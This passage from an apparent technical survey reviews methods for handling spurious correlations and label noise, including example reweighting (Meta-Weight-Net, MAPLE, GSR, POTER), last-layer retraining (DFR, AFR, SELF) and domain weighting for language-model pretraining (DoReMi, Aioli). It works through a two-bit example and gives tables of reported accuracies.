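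The results with wrong labels are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the training labels at random and kept 1,000 clean images as the trusted set. The one-step rule reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training, but random weights reached 86.1%. They suspect that random weights act as a strong regulariser. When all the wrong labels were for a single class and the trusted set had 100 clean images, the one-step rule reached 86.7% and random weights only 69.5%. Fine-tuning an early-stopped network on the same 100 images gave 85.2%.

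Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) independently tested the rule in *Meta-Weight-Net*, using CIFAR-10 with varying degrees of class imbalance. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, the rule raised accuracy from 70.4% to 74.2%. At a ratio of 10 it lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 85.2%, and with equal classes from 92.9% to 89.3%.

### Two meanings of a high loss

Ren and colleagues point out that older weighting methods use the loss in contradictory ways. Methods for imbalanced data give high-loss examples more weight because they often come from small classes, while methods for noisy data give them less because their labels are often wrong.

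The conflict is severe for spurious correlations. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A model that predicts from the background would have a high loss on both sets of images.

Shu and colleagues learn from the trusted data whether a high loss should raise or lower the weight. Their Meta-Weight-Net is a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units that takes an example's loss as its input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Each training step has three parts:

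1. Take a trial step on the main model with the current weights.
2. Adjust the small network to lower the trusted loss of the trial model.
3. Recompute the weights and take the real step from the original parameters.

The learned weight rose with an example's loss when the classes were unequal in size and fell with it when 40% of the labels were wrong. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shopping photographs with unreliable labels from the sellers' text, the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased, so moderately hard examples received the most weight. Accuracy on this dataset was 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 73.5% for the best competing method.

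In the two-bit example, a weight that rises with the loss would be enough to favour the minority examples. The ERM predictor's loss is at most 0.240 on majority examples and at least 0.855 on minority ones, so a threshold between these values separates them. But any function of the loss alone gives a rare example and a mislabelled one the same weight if their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* (2022) makes the weight depend on the class as well as the loss. This would not separate the birds above either, since both kinds are labelled "waterbird".

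Gradients contain more information than losses because they also depend on the input, but in the two-bit case they cannot separate mislabeled examples from genuine minority examples. If both bits are +1 and someone wrongly records the label as −1, the example is identical to a minority example in which both bits are wrong. Photographs contain much more detail, so a method can in principle detect a wrong label from the bird itself.

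### Retraining for every change of the weights

*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAPLE, which trains a network from scratch until it converges, evaluates it on validation data, adjusts the weights and starts again. The adjustment uses the same dot product as the one-step rule, but with the gradients at the end of training. On CelebA, the group weights changed over about 100 rounds. To reduce the computation this repeated training requires, MAPLE limits the number of examples in each round.

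This limit may also help the weights work. Positive weights lose their effect in a network that fits all its training data, but leaving an example out still has an effect.

MAPLE can also combine weights with an invariance penalty, because its outer problem can minimise any measure of robustness. If that measure is the IRMv1 or V-REx objective, the outer step needs environment labels instead of group labels. The network trains only on the weighted loss, and MAPLE calculates the penalty on held-out data, so the network cannot reduce the penalty to zero just by memorising the training examples.

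Zhou and colleagues tested this with a standard image network on two datasets with added spurious features. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last row shows results for ordinary training on data without the spurious features.

| Method | ColoredObject | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| IRMv1 as a training penalty | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| MAPLE with IRMv1 | 87.4 | 82.9 |
| V-REx as a training penalty | 73.8 | 50.1 |
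| MAPLE with V-REx | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| ERM without spurious features | 87.9 | 83.7 |

The gains are large, but the penalty still favours the same predictor when it is moved to the outer problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for linear models if every combination of stable features, spurious features and labels can occur. To show that MAPLE finds them, they also assume that the best stable predictor has the lowest value of the outer objective. The altered two-bit problem, in which X1 is wrong 10% of the time, violates this assumption for IRMv1 with a large penalty weight.

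They also argue that MAPLE should overfit less than direct training with the penalty, because a dataset has fewer weights than a network has parameters. Their bound on the overfitting error does not depend on the size of the network, but it grows with the number of possible weightings. If each weight can only be 0 or 1 and validation data make up 10% of the total, as in these experiments, the bound is more than 3.5 times the largest possible error. It therefore guarantees nothing, and the evidence for the argument is experimental.

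Zhou and colleagues used CVaR on the validation data, with α = 20%, as the outer objective for Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. CVaR would still fail with labels as noisy as those in the two-bit example.

Wang and colleagues report that ProME, which also combines an invariance penalty with group-balanced data, reaches an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same group labels. They took the earlier results from the original publications, so the training protocols differ.

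### Influence functions

Unlike the one-step rule and MAPLE, an influence function accounts for how the other training examples affect the parameter change when one weight changes. At the solution of the inner problem, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so if wᵢ increases slightly, the parameters have to move until the sum is zero again. They move by −H⁻¹gᵢ per unit of extra weight, where H is the Hessian of the weighted loss (the matrix of its second derivatives), and the trusted loss changes by −h · H⁻¹gᵢ.

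In the two-bit example, H has ones on the diagonal and the correlation between the bits, 0.35, off the diagonal. The table compares the two measures at the ERM solution. A positive value means extra weight would lower the trusted loss.

| Case | Group | Dot product, h · g | Influence, h · H⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits agree with Y | Majority | −0.043 | −0.032 |
| Only X1 agrees | Minority | 1.056 | 1.625 |
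| Only X2 agrees | Majority | −0.559 | −0.860 |
| Neither agrees | Minority | 0.735 | 0.544 |

The signs are the same, but the influence function puts more emphasis on examples in which the two bits disagree. Because the bits usually agree, the data constrain the sum of the two coefficients more tightly than their difference, so a gradient of the same size changes the difference more.

For a network with 25 million parameters, H would have more than 600 trillion entries. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, reduce the problem by reweighting only the data for the last layer, which may have about 2,000 parameters. Their method, GSR, works as follows:

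1. Train the whole network with ERM on about 90% of the training data, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Fit the last layer to the remaining 10%, using the current example weights and a penalty on large coefficients.
3. Measure the loss of each group on half of the group-labelled validation data.
4. Calculate each example's influence on each group's loss, and average these with group weights from group DRO's exponential update.
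5. Adjust the example weights and return to step 2. At the end, keep the last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation data.

The penalty in step 2 gives the inner problem a single solution, which makes the influence formula exact. The examples in steps 2 to 5 must be new to the network, because weights would have little effect on examples it already fits.

The table gives worst-group accuracies reported by Qiao and colleagues.

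| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| GSR with dot products | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| GSR with influence functions | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

Using influence functions instead of dot products improved the result on every dataset, by 0.7 to 5.4 points. GSR, which used no group labels for the training data, slightly outperformed group DRO on average but lost some average accuracy.

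MAPLE's strong image results did not carry over to the two text datasets, where Qiao and colleagues' own implementation scored five or six points below group DRO. The figures in the MAPLE row for the two image datasets match those of Zhou and colleagues, so the row is only a partial independent check of the method.

Qiao and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data for the last layer. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples in Waterbirds received weights close to zero. However, the trusted labels and the labels used to train the rest of the network were clean. The test shows that GSR can down-weight mislabelled examples when it refits the last layer, but not that it works when the whole training set is noisy.

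### Weights from optimal transport

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) introduces POTER, a method that addresses rare and mislabelled examples together when there is noise throughout the training set. POTER calculates the weights once, before training, without using the loss. Three of its developers also proposed the hierarchical ambiguity set for group DRO.

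*Optimal transport* is the problem of moving the mass of one distribution onto another while minimizing the total distance moved. Here it moves the training examples onto a reference set of validation examples, using the squared distance between their features. The solution assigns each training example a *potential* fᵢ, which measures how much the total distance would rise if that example held more of the mass. Examples that are far from the reference set, or in overcrowded regions of the training data, have high potentials.

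The algorithm has five steps:

1. Calculate features for all examples with a pretrained network that has not seen the task.
2. Build the reference set from validation examples in the minority groups. For Waterbirds, these are 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.
3. Solve the transport problem separately for each label, so that training examples labelled "waterbird" can move only to reference waterbirds.
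4. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Rescale the weights so that each class has the same total, and cap the largest.
5. Train the network once with ERM, sampling examples according to their weights.

A toy example shows how one rule can handle both problems. Two numbers describe each picture. The first is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for land and 0 for water. For the label "waterbird", the whole reference set is at (1, 1), a waterbird on land. The potential is then the squared distance to that point, apart from a constant. The table uses τ = 0.5.

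| Picture labelled "waterbird" | Features | Potential | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on land, mislabelled | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water, mislabelled | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.02 |

The majority example and the mislabelled ones all lose weight because each differs from the reference in some way. This works only if the pretrained features distinguish the birds. If the first number were 0.3 instead of 1 for waterbirds, the mislabelled landbird on land would have a potential of 0.09 and a relative weight of 0.84.

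With many reference points, transport measures more than distance, because the training examples must share a limited amount of reference mass. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with distances to the nearest reference examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on the standard datasets, with average accuracy in brackets. Like SSA, GIC predicts the missing group labels. LEIA corrects the model's outputs in the parts of feature space where its errors are concentrated.

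| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) | 58.6 (92.1) |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0 (92.2) | 89.8 (92.8) | 69.9 (88.2) |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3 (89.6) | 89.4 (91.9) | 72.5 (90.0) |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7 (93.3) | 85.0 (95.2) | 72.9 (90.9) |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 (92.7) | 90.4 (91.2) | 71.0 (89.9) |
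| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6 (92.7) | 89.3 (92.6) | 69.0 (89.9) |

On clean data, POTER is about as good as the best of these methods but not clearly better. Its leads over LEIA on Waterbirds and SSA on CelebA are within the variation between runs, and it is behind two methods on CivilComments. Most of the other figures come from earlier publications. The comparison also omits GSR, whose reported accuracy is higher than POTER's on Waterbirds and CivilComments but lower on CelebA.

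Once the features are available, the transport calculation takes less than five seconds even for the largest dataset. Choosing τ and the cap still requires several training runs (eight combinations for Waterbirds).

### Tests with wrong labels

POTER's advantage is much clearer when the training labels are noisy. Jo and colleagues first flipped each training label with the same probability. They compared POTER with two other methods designed for noisy labels. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then refits the last layer. END uses the model's uncertainty to decide which examples to sample more often, and trains the network twice. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

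| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no added noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 15.1 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

JTT's collapse confirms that a high loss is a poor guide when many labels are wrong. END comes closest to Jo and colleagues' method at 30% noise, and the two perform almost equally on CelebA. The figures for JTT and END come from the END paper, while Jo and colleagues ran the other methods themselves.

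POTER had no such advantage on CivilComments. At 30% noise it reached 63.1%, compared with 62.9% for KNN-RAD and 63.3% for AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. Jo and colleagues explain that the main imbalance in this dataset is between toxic and non-toxic comments, so balancing the two classes already achieves much of the possible gain.

In a second test, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, while KNN-RAD reached 7.5% and 63.7%. KNN-RAD corrects each label using its neighbours, which fails when most of the similar examples are also mislabelled.

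The two tests used different reference sets. When the noise was confined to the minority groups, the reference set contained only minority examples, as in the standard setting. When the noise was in all groups, the reference set contained equal numbers of majority and minority examples within each class. A user would therefore need to know what kind of noise to expect, or try both versions on clean validation data.

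POTER also depends on the quality of the validation labels. Jo and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds reference set to about 60 images and still obtained 89.8% accuracy. With 30% of the reference labels wrong, accuracy fell to 82.5%. Without any group labels, it was 89.3% when they used all the validation images as the reference and chose the settings by average accuracy. But the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, unlike those in an ordinary validation set. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation data.

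These results and those for GSR come from the methods' own developers. POTER's theory covers only how the weights are calculated and gives no guarantee about the trained model's accuracy.

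## Retraining only the last layer

Two of the methods above, GSR and ProME, finish by refitting a network's last layer. This linear layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so refitting it can help only if those outputs already represent the stable feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained by ERM often do represent it, but that their last layer gives too much weight to the spurious feature.

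### What ERM features contain

Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and trained it on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
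|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network's training images included no waterbirds on land. On images with the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained without backgrounds.

A more direct test is to fit a new linear classifier to the network's features and see whether it can decode the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows one of two other digits, one of two garments, or a car or truck. The researchers trained small networks from scratch, then fitted a logistic regression to the networks' features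 on a group-balanced set. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, this classifier's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained without the top digits.

When the top digit always matched the label in training, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but the new classifier still reached about 99% with digits in the bottom half. A network can reach some of this accuracy without having learned the stable feature in training. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network that had seen only the top digits, and it reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on vehicles. With a perfect correlation, the networks trained on whole images did no better than this control on garments and vehicles, so a few exceptions in the training data seem to matter when the stable feature is hard to learn.

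Worst-group accuracy after refitting also depends on the strength of the correlation. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, it was 93.8% when colour matched the class in 80% of the training images and 80.4% when colour matched in 99.5%. In the second case, the ERM network itself scored zero.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a training method, deep feature reweighting (DFR):

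1. Train the whole network with ERM, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels, usually the validation set. Keep all the examples in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Record the frozen network's features for these examples and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
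5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different draws and average the coefficients.

DFR tunes only the strength of the penalty, by fitting the classifier on half of the validation data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.

In the two-bit example, suppose the frozen network supplies two features, the stable bit X1 and the spurious bit X2. Their errors are independent, so logistic regression gives each bit a coefficient equal to half the log-odds difference between its two values, which is ln(share right/share wrong). In the pooled training data, X1 is right 75% of the time and X2 85%. The coefficients are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so the score has the sign of X2 whenever the bits disagree. In a group-balanced set, X2 is right half the time, so its coefficient is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while X1 is still right 75% of the time and keeps its coefficient. The score then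 depends only on X1, and worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 75%.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while a balanced draw from the Waterbirds validation set has only 532 images, so an unpenalised classifier could easily fit them all, even by using irrelevant features. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging over three draws instead of using one also raised accuracy on CelebA, from about 85% to 88.6%.

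The next table compares the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, of DFR, ERM and group DRO. It includes two versions of DFR that take the balanced set from the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR, validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR, training data the network has already seen | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
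| DFR, training data with minority groups withheld from the network | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

DFR with validation data roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. Its average accuracy is 0.7 to 4.9 points below ERM's. The ERM baseline is weak on the image datasets, and DFR gains only about seven points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA over the better-tuned ERM results of Idrissi and colleagues.

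As with GSR, the data for refitting should be new to the network. In the last two rows, an ERM network trained on CelebA without blond men in the first stage had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%. Refitting raised it to 89.0%, eight points higher than when the first stage included blond men.

DFR needs no group labels for the network's own training data, but finding the rare examples still takes work. The smallest validation groups have 133 images on Waterbirds, 182 on CelebA and 613 sentence pairs on MultiNLI, so one balanced draw contains 532, 728 and 3,678 examples, respectively. To find all 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set, someone would have to record the gender in 3,056 pictures of blond people.

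### Better features or a better last layer?

If ERM features are good enough, group DRO may also work mainly by learning a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, after DFR refitted the last layer, neither group DRO nor reweighting improved on ERM by more than one or two points.

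DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images where the validation data came from later years than the training data. The last layers of these networks were already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features, rather than the features themselves. Their comparison measures only how well a linear classifier can predict the label from the features, which could still differ in other ways.

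The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and DFR. Without any training on Waterbirds, its features gave 94%, partly because ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the same bird species. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 88.2% this way. Because pretraining supplies most of the stable features, Waterbirds is poor evidence that ERM learns them despite a spurious correlation.

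CelebA is better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 73.1% on it with ImageNet features alone and 85.0% with a network trained only on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on that dataset reached 53.9%, probably because the training set is too small to learn good features from scratch.

### Using fewer group labels

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the balanced set with weights based on the network's errors. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(−γp) times a factor that balances the classes, where p is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 34 times as much as one with p = 0.9.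 A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

Unlike JTT, AFR does not have to stop training the first network before it memorises the exceptions, because AFR looks for errors on new data. AFR added 6% to ERM's training time on average, compared with 205% for JTT. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It still needs group labels to choose γ and the penalty, but on Waterbirds about five labelled images were enough for most of the gain. DFR overfitted to so few images and did worse than ERM.

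AFR's weights cannot always balance the groups. Blond women are the second-worst group in CelebA and outnumber blond men so heavily that they receive much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Refitting with true group weights reached 86%.

Noisy labels cause another problem, as the two-bit example shows. Without the penalty, AFR's refitted layer follows X1 only if γ is between about 2.1 and 3.2. At lower γ, it follows X2 whenever the bits disagree. At higher γ, the examples in which both bits are wrong get so much weight that the layer predicts the opposite of both bits when they agree.

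In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer using only class labels, on held-out data balanced by class rather than by group. They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which obtains labels only for the held-out examples on which the final ERM network disagrees with a copy from earlier in training, then finetunes the last layer on these examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CivilComments figures use four broad groups instead of 16 overlapping ones, so they are not comparable with those above.

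| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | None | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 61.4 |
| Class-balanced last layer | None | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| SELF | Settings | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| DFR | Last layer and settings | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

The Waterbirds result does not show that group labels are unnecessary, because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced and balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups. In CelebA, only 6% of the validation images of blond people show men, and class balancing scores 13 points below DFR. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

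SELF comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. LaBonte and colleagues also tried splitting the training data, running ERM on one part and refitting a class-balanced last layer on the other. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data. They have no explanation for the gain, since both parts have the same group imbalance.

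### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection appear next to a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to fill this missing group in the validation and test sets.

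| Group | ERM accuracy (%) | DFR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and accuracy on that group rose by 21 points. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined, the lowest accuracy of any group, rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

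After DFR, accuracy is higher with a patch than without one in both classes. A classifier that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. The difference may be because pasted patches look different from real ones. If so, the balanced set contains a new spurious feature, since real patches appear with benign lesions and pasted ones with malignant lesions. Balancing the groups would not remove this feature, because the group labels don't record whether a patch is real or pasted.

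To see what the classifier used, Le and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. DFR had set 96% of the coefficients to zero, including those of features that responded mainly to the patch. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The last layer has only one coefficient for each such feature, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion while discarding the response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalise.

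Retraining the last layer also had limited success on two other medical datasets. Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR rarely improved networks for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays, where the spurious feature is a chest drain used in treatment. They suspect that the networks already weighted their features well. Qiu and colleagues predicted pneumonia using X-rays from two sources, with the source as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 4.4% for ERM, 56.0% for AFR and 59.8% for DFR, so both methods improved greatly on ERM but were not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

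### Several spurious features and very small groups

Each additional binary spurious feature doubles the number of groups and makes the rarest much smaller. Suppose a held-out set has 20,000 images in two equal classes, and each spurious feature independently disagrees with the label 5% of the time.

| Spurious features | Groups | Expected size of smallest group | Size of balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
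| 1 | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 3 | 16 | about 1 | about 20 |

With three spurious features, DFR would have to fit a classifier with thousands of coefficients to about 20 images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection but does not test it with a controlled number of spurious features. CivilComments is a milder case, where a comment can mention any of eight kinds of identity. Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contained it, and DFR still scored 14.5 points higher than ERM.

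Bender and colleagues tested DFR with a single spurious feature and only 1,000 images. The feature's correlation with the label was 0.96, which leaves about ten images in each minority group if both attributes are evenly split. In one task, the model had to recognise smiles, and the spurious feature was a copyright tag. DFR raised average accuracy across the four groups only from 51.3% to 53.0%. Their own method, which generates new images and uses a teacher model to check whether the relevant feature has changed, reached 79.6%. However, the teacher was trained on data without the spurious correlation, and few users would have such a model.

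### Larger pretrained models

Bender and colleagues also applied DFR to UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. The task was to detect cancer, with the hospital as the spurious feature. DFR raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 73.6% with UNI frozen throughout, and from 67.9% to 68.3% after fine-tuning. For a small network trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.9%. Large-scale pretraining had not removed the problem, and refitting UNI's last layer recovered little of the lost accuracy. The results come from one dataset of 1,000 images, and the developers of a competing method ran the test.

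Earlier work on ImageNet networks found a similar limit. These networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer on images without their original textures, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81.4%. All the text results above come from BERT, which is very small by current standards, so they may not apply to today's language models.

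### Testing the method on a new dataset

Last-layer retraining presupposes that a linear classifier can read the stable feature from the frozen network, including in the rare groups. Someone must also have identified the spurious feature, at least well enough to choose the settings, and each group needs enough examples that the network has not memorised. One can check these conditions as follows:

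1. Refit the last layer on several balanced draws and report test accuracy for *every* group, since the worst group may change.
2. Compare the result with ERM tuned on the same group labels, and with the same refitting applied to the pretrained network before fine-tuning. The second comparison shows how much of the stable feature came from pretraining.
3. Where possible, train a network on data without the spurious feature. If it does much better on such data than the refitted model does on its worst group, the features may be the problem.
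4. Repeat the refitting with half as many labelled examples per group. A large drop suggests that more labels would help.
5. Add the spurious feature to test inputs or remove it, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many predictions change. This can reveal mixed features that group accuracies hide, provided the edits look like the real thing.

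## Language models, reward models and trained agents

The models in the experiments described so far assign each input one of a few labels. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and developers usually train it further on human preferences or other rewards. Group weights and invariance penalties can be adapted to these settings, but the groups are different, and many of the studies have a different aim.

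Weights lose their effect in a network that fits all its training data. This is less of a problem for language models, which typically train on each text only once during pretraining, the long first stage of their training (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*). Their loss therefore stays well above zero, and the weights can still affect the final model.

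### Weights for text domains

Pretraining data combine several *domains*, such as Wikipedia, program code and web pages, which are more like environments than like label-by-feature groups. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose how much of each domain to include:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains, and record each domain's average weight over the run.
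3. Discard the proxy. Sample a new dataset in proportion to these weights and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The objective in step 2 is to

minimise over θ the maximum over α of Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)],

where Lᵢ is the average loss per token in domain i and the weights αᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*. It is similar to regret, with the reference model's loss in place of the lowest achievable loss, and it keeps text that no model can predict well from dominating the weights. The domain weights follow group DRO's usual exponential update.

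On The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, the method raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of ArXiv research papers from 11% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the new mixture. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models, with 280 million parameters each, took 8% of the computing power used to train the large model.

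The large model's loss was lower in every domain, even those that had lost most of their share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples. This would leave more room for moderately predictable text, which they suggest also helps with other domains.

In this procedure, group DRO directly trains only the proxy model. The next table compares the proxy with a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. The losses are per token, and lower is better.

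| Size | Training | Loss in worst domain | Average loss | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| 280 million | Group DRO (proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million | New mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion | Group DRO (proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | New mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

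At a billion parameters, the proxy model trained with group DRO was worse than the default model in every domain, but the domain weights it produced still gave a better data mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by domain weights works less well than resampling the data. The billion-parameter proxy also gave more weight to a different collection of web text than a smaller proxy did, so the procedure doesn't produce a unique mixture.

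Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, could not reproduce a consistent benefit from this kind of method. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of text sources and compared DoReMi and several other methods with sampling equally from each source. No existing method beat equal sampling on all six combinations. In the worst case, a method's perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) was 6.9 points worse than with equal sampling.

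Chen and colleagues attribute this to the methods not accurately capturing how training on one domain affects the others. DoReMi's update, for example, implicitly assumes that more text from a domain lowers the loss only in that domain. They propose estimating these effects during training, and their method beat using equal amounts of text from each domain on all six combinations, by 0.27 perplexity points on average.

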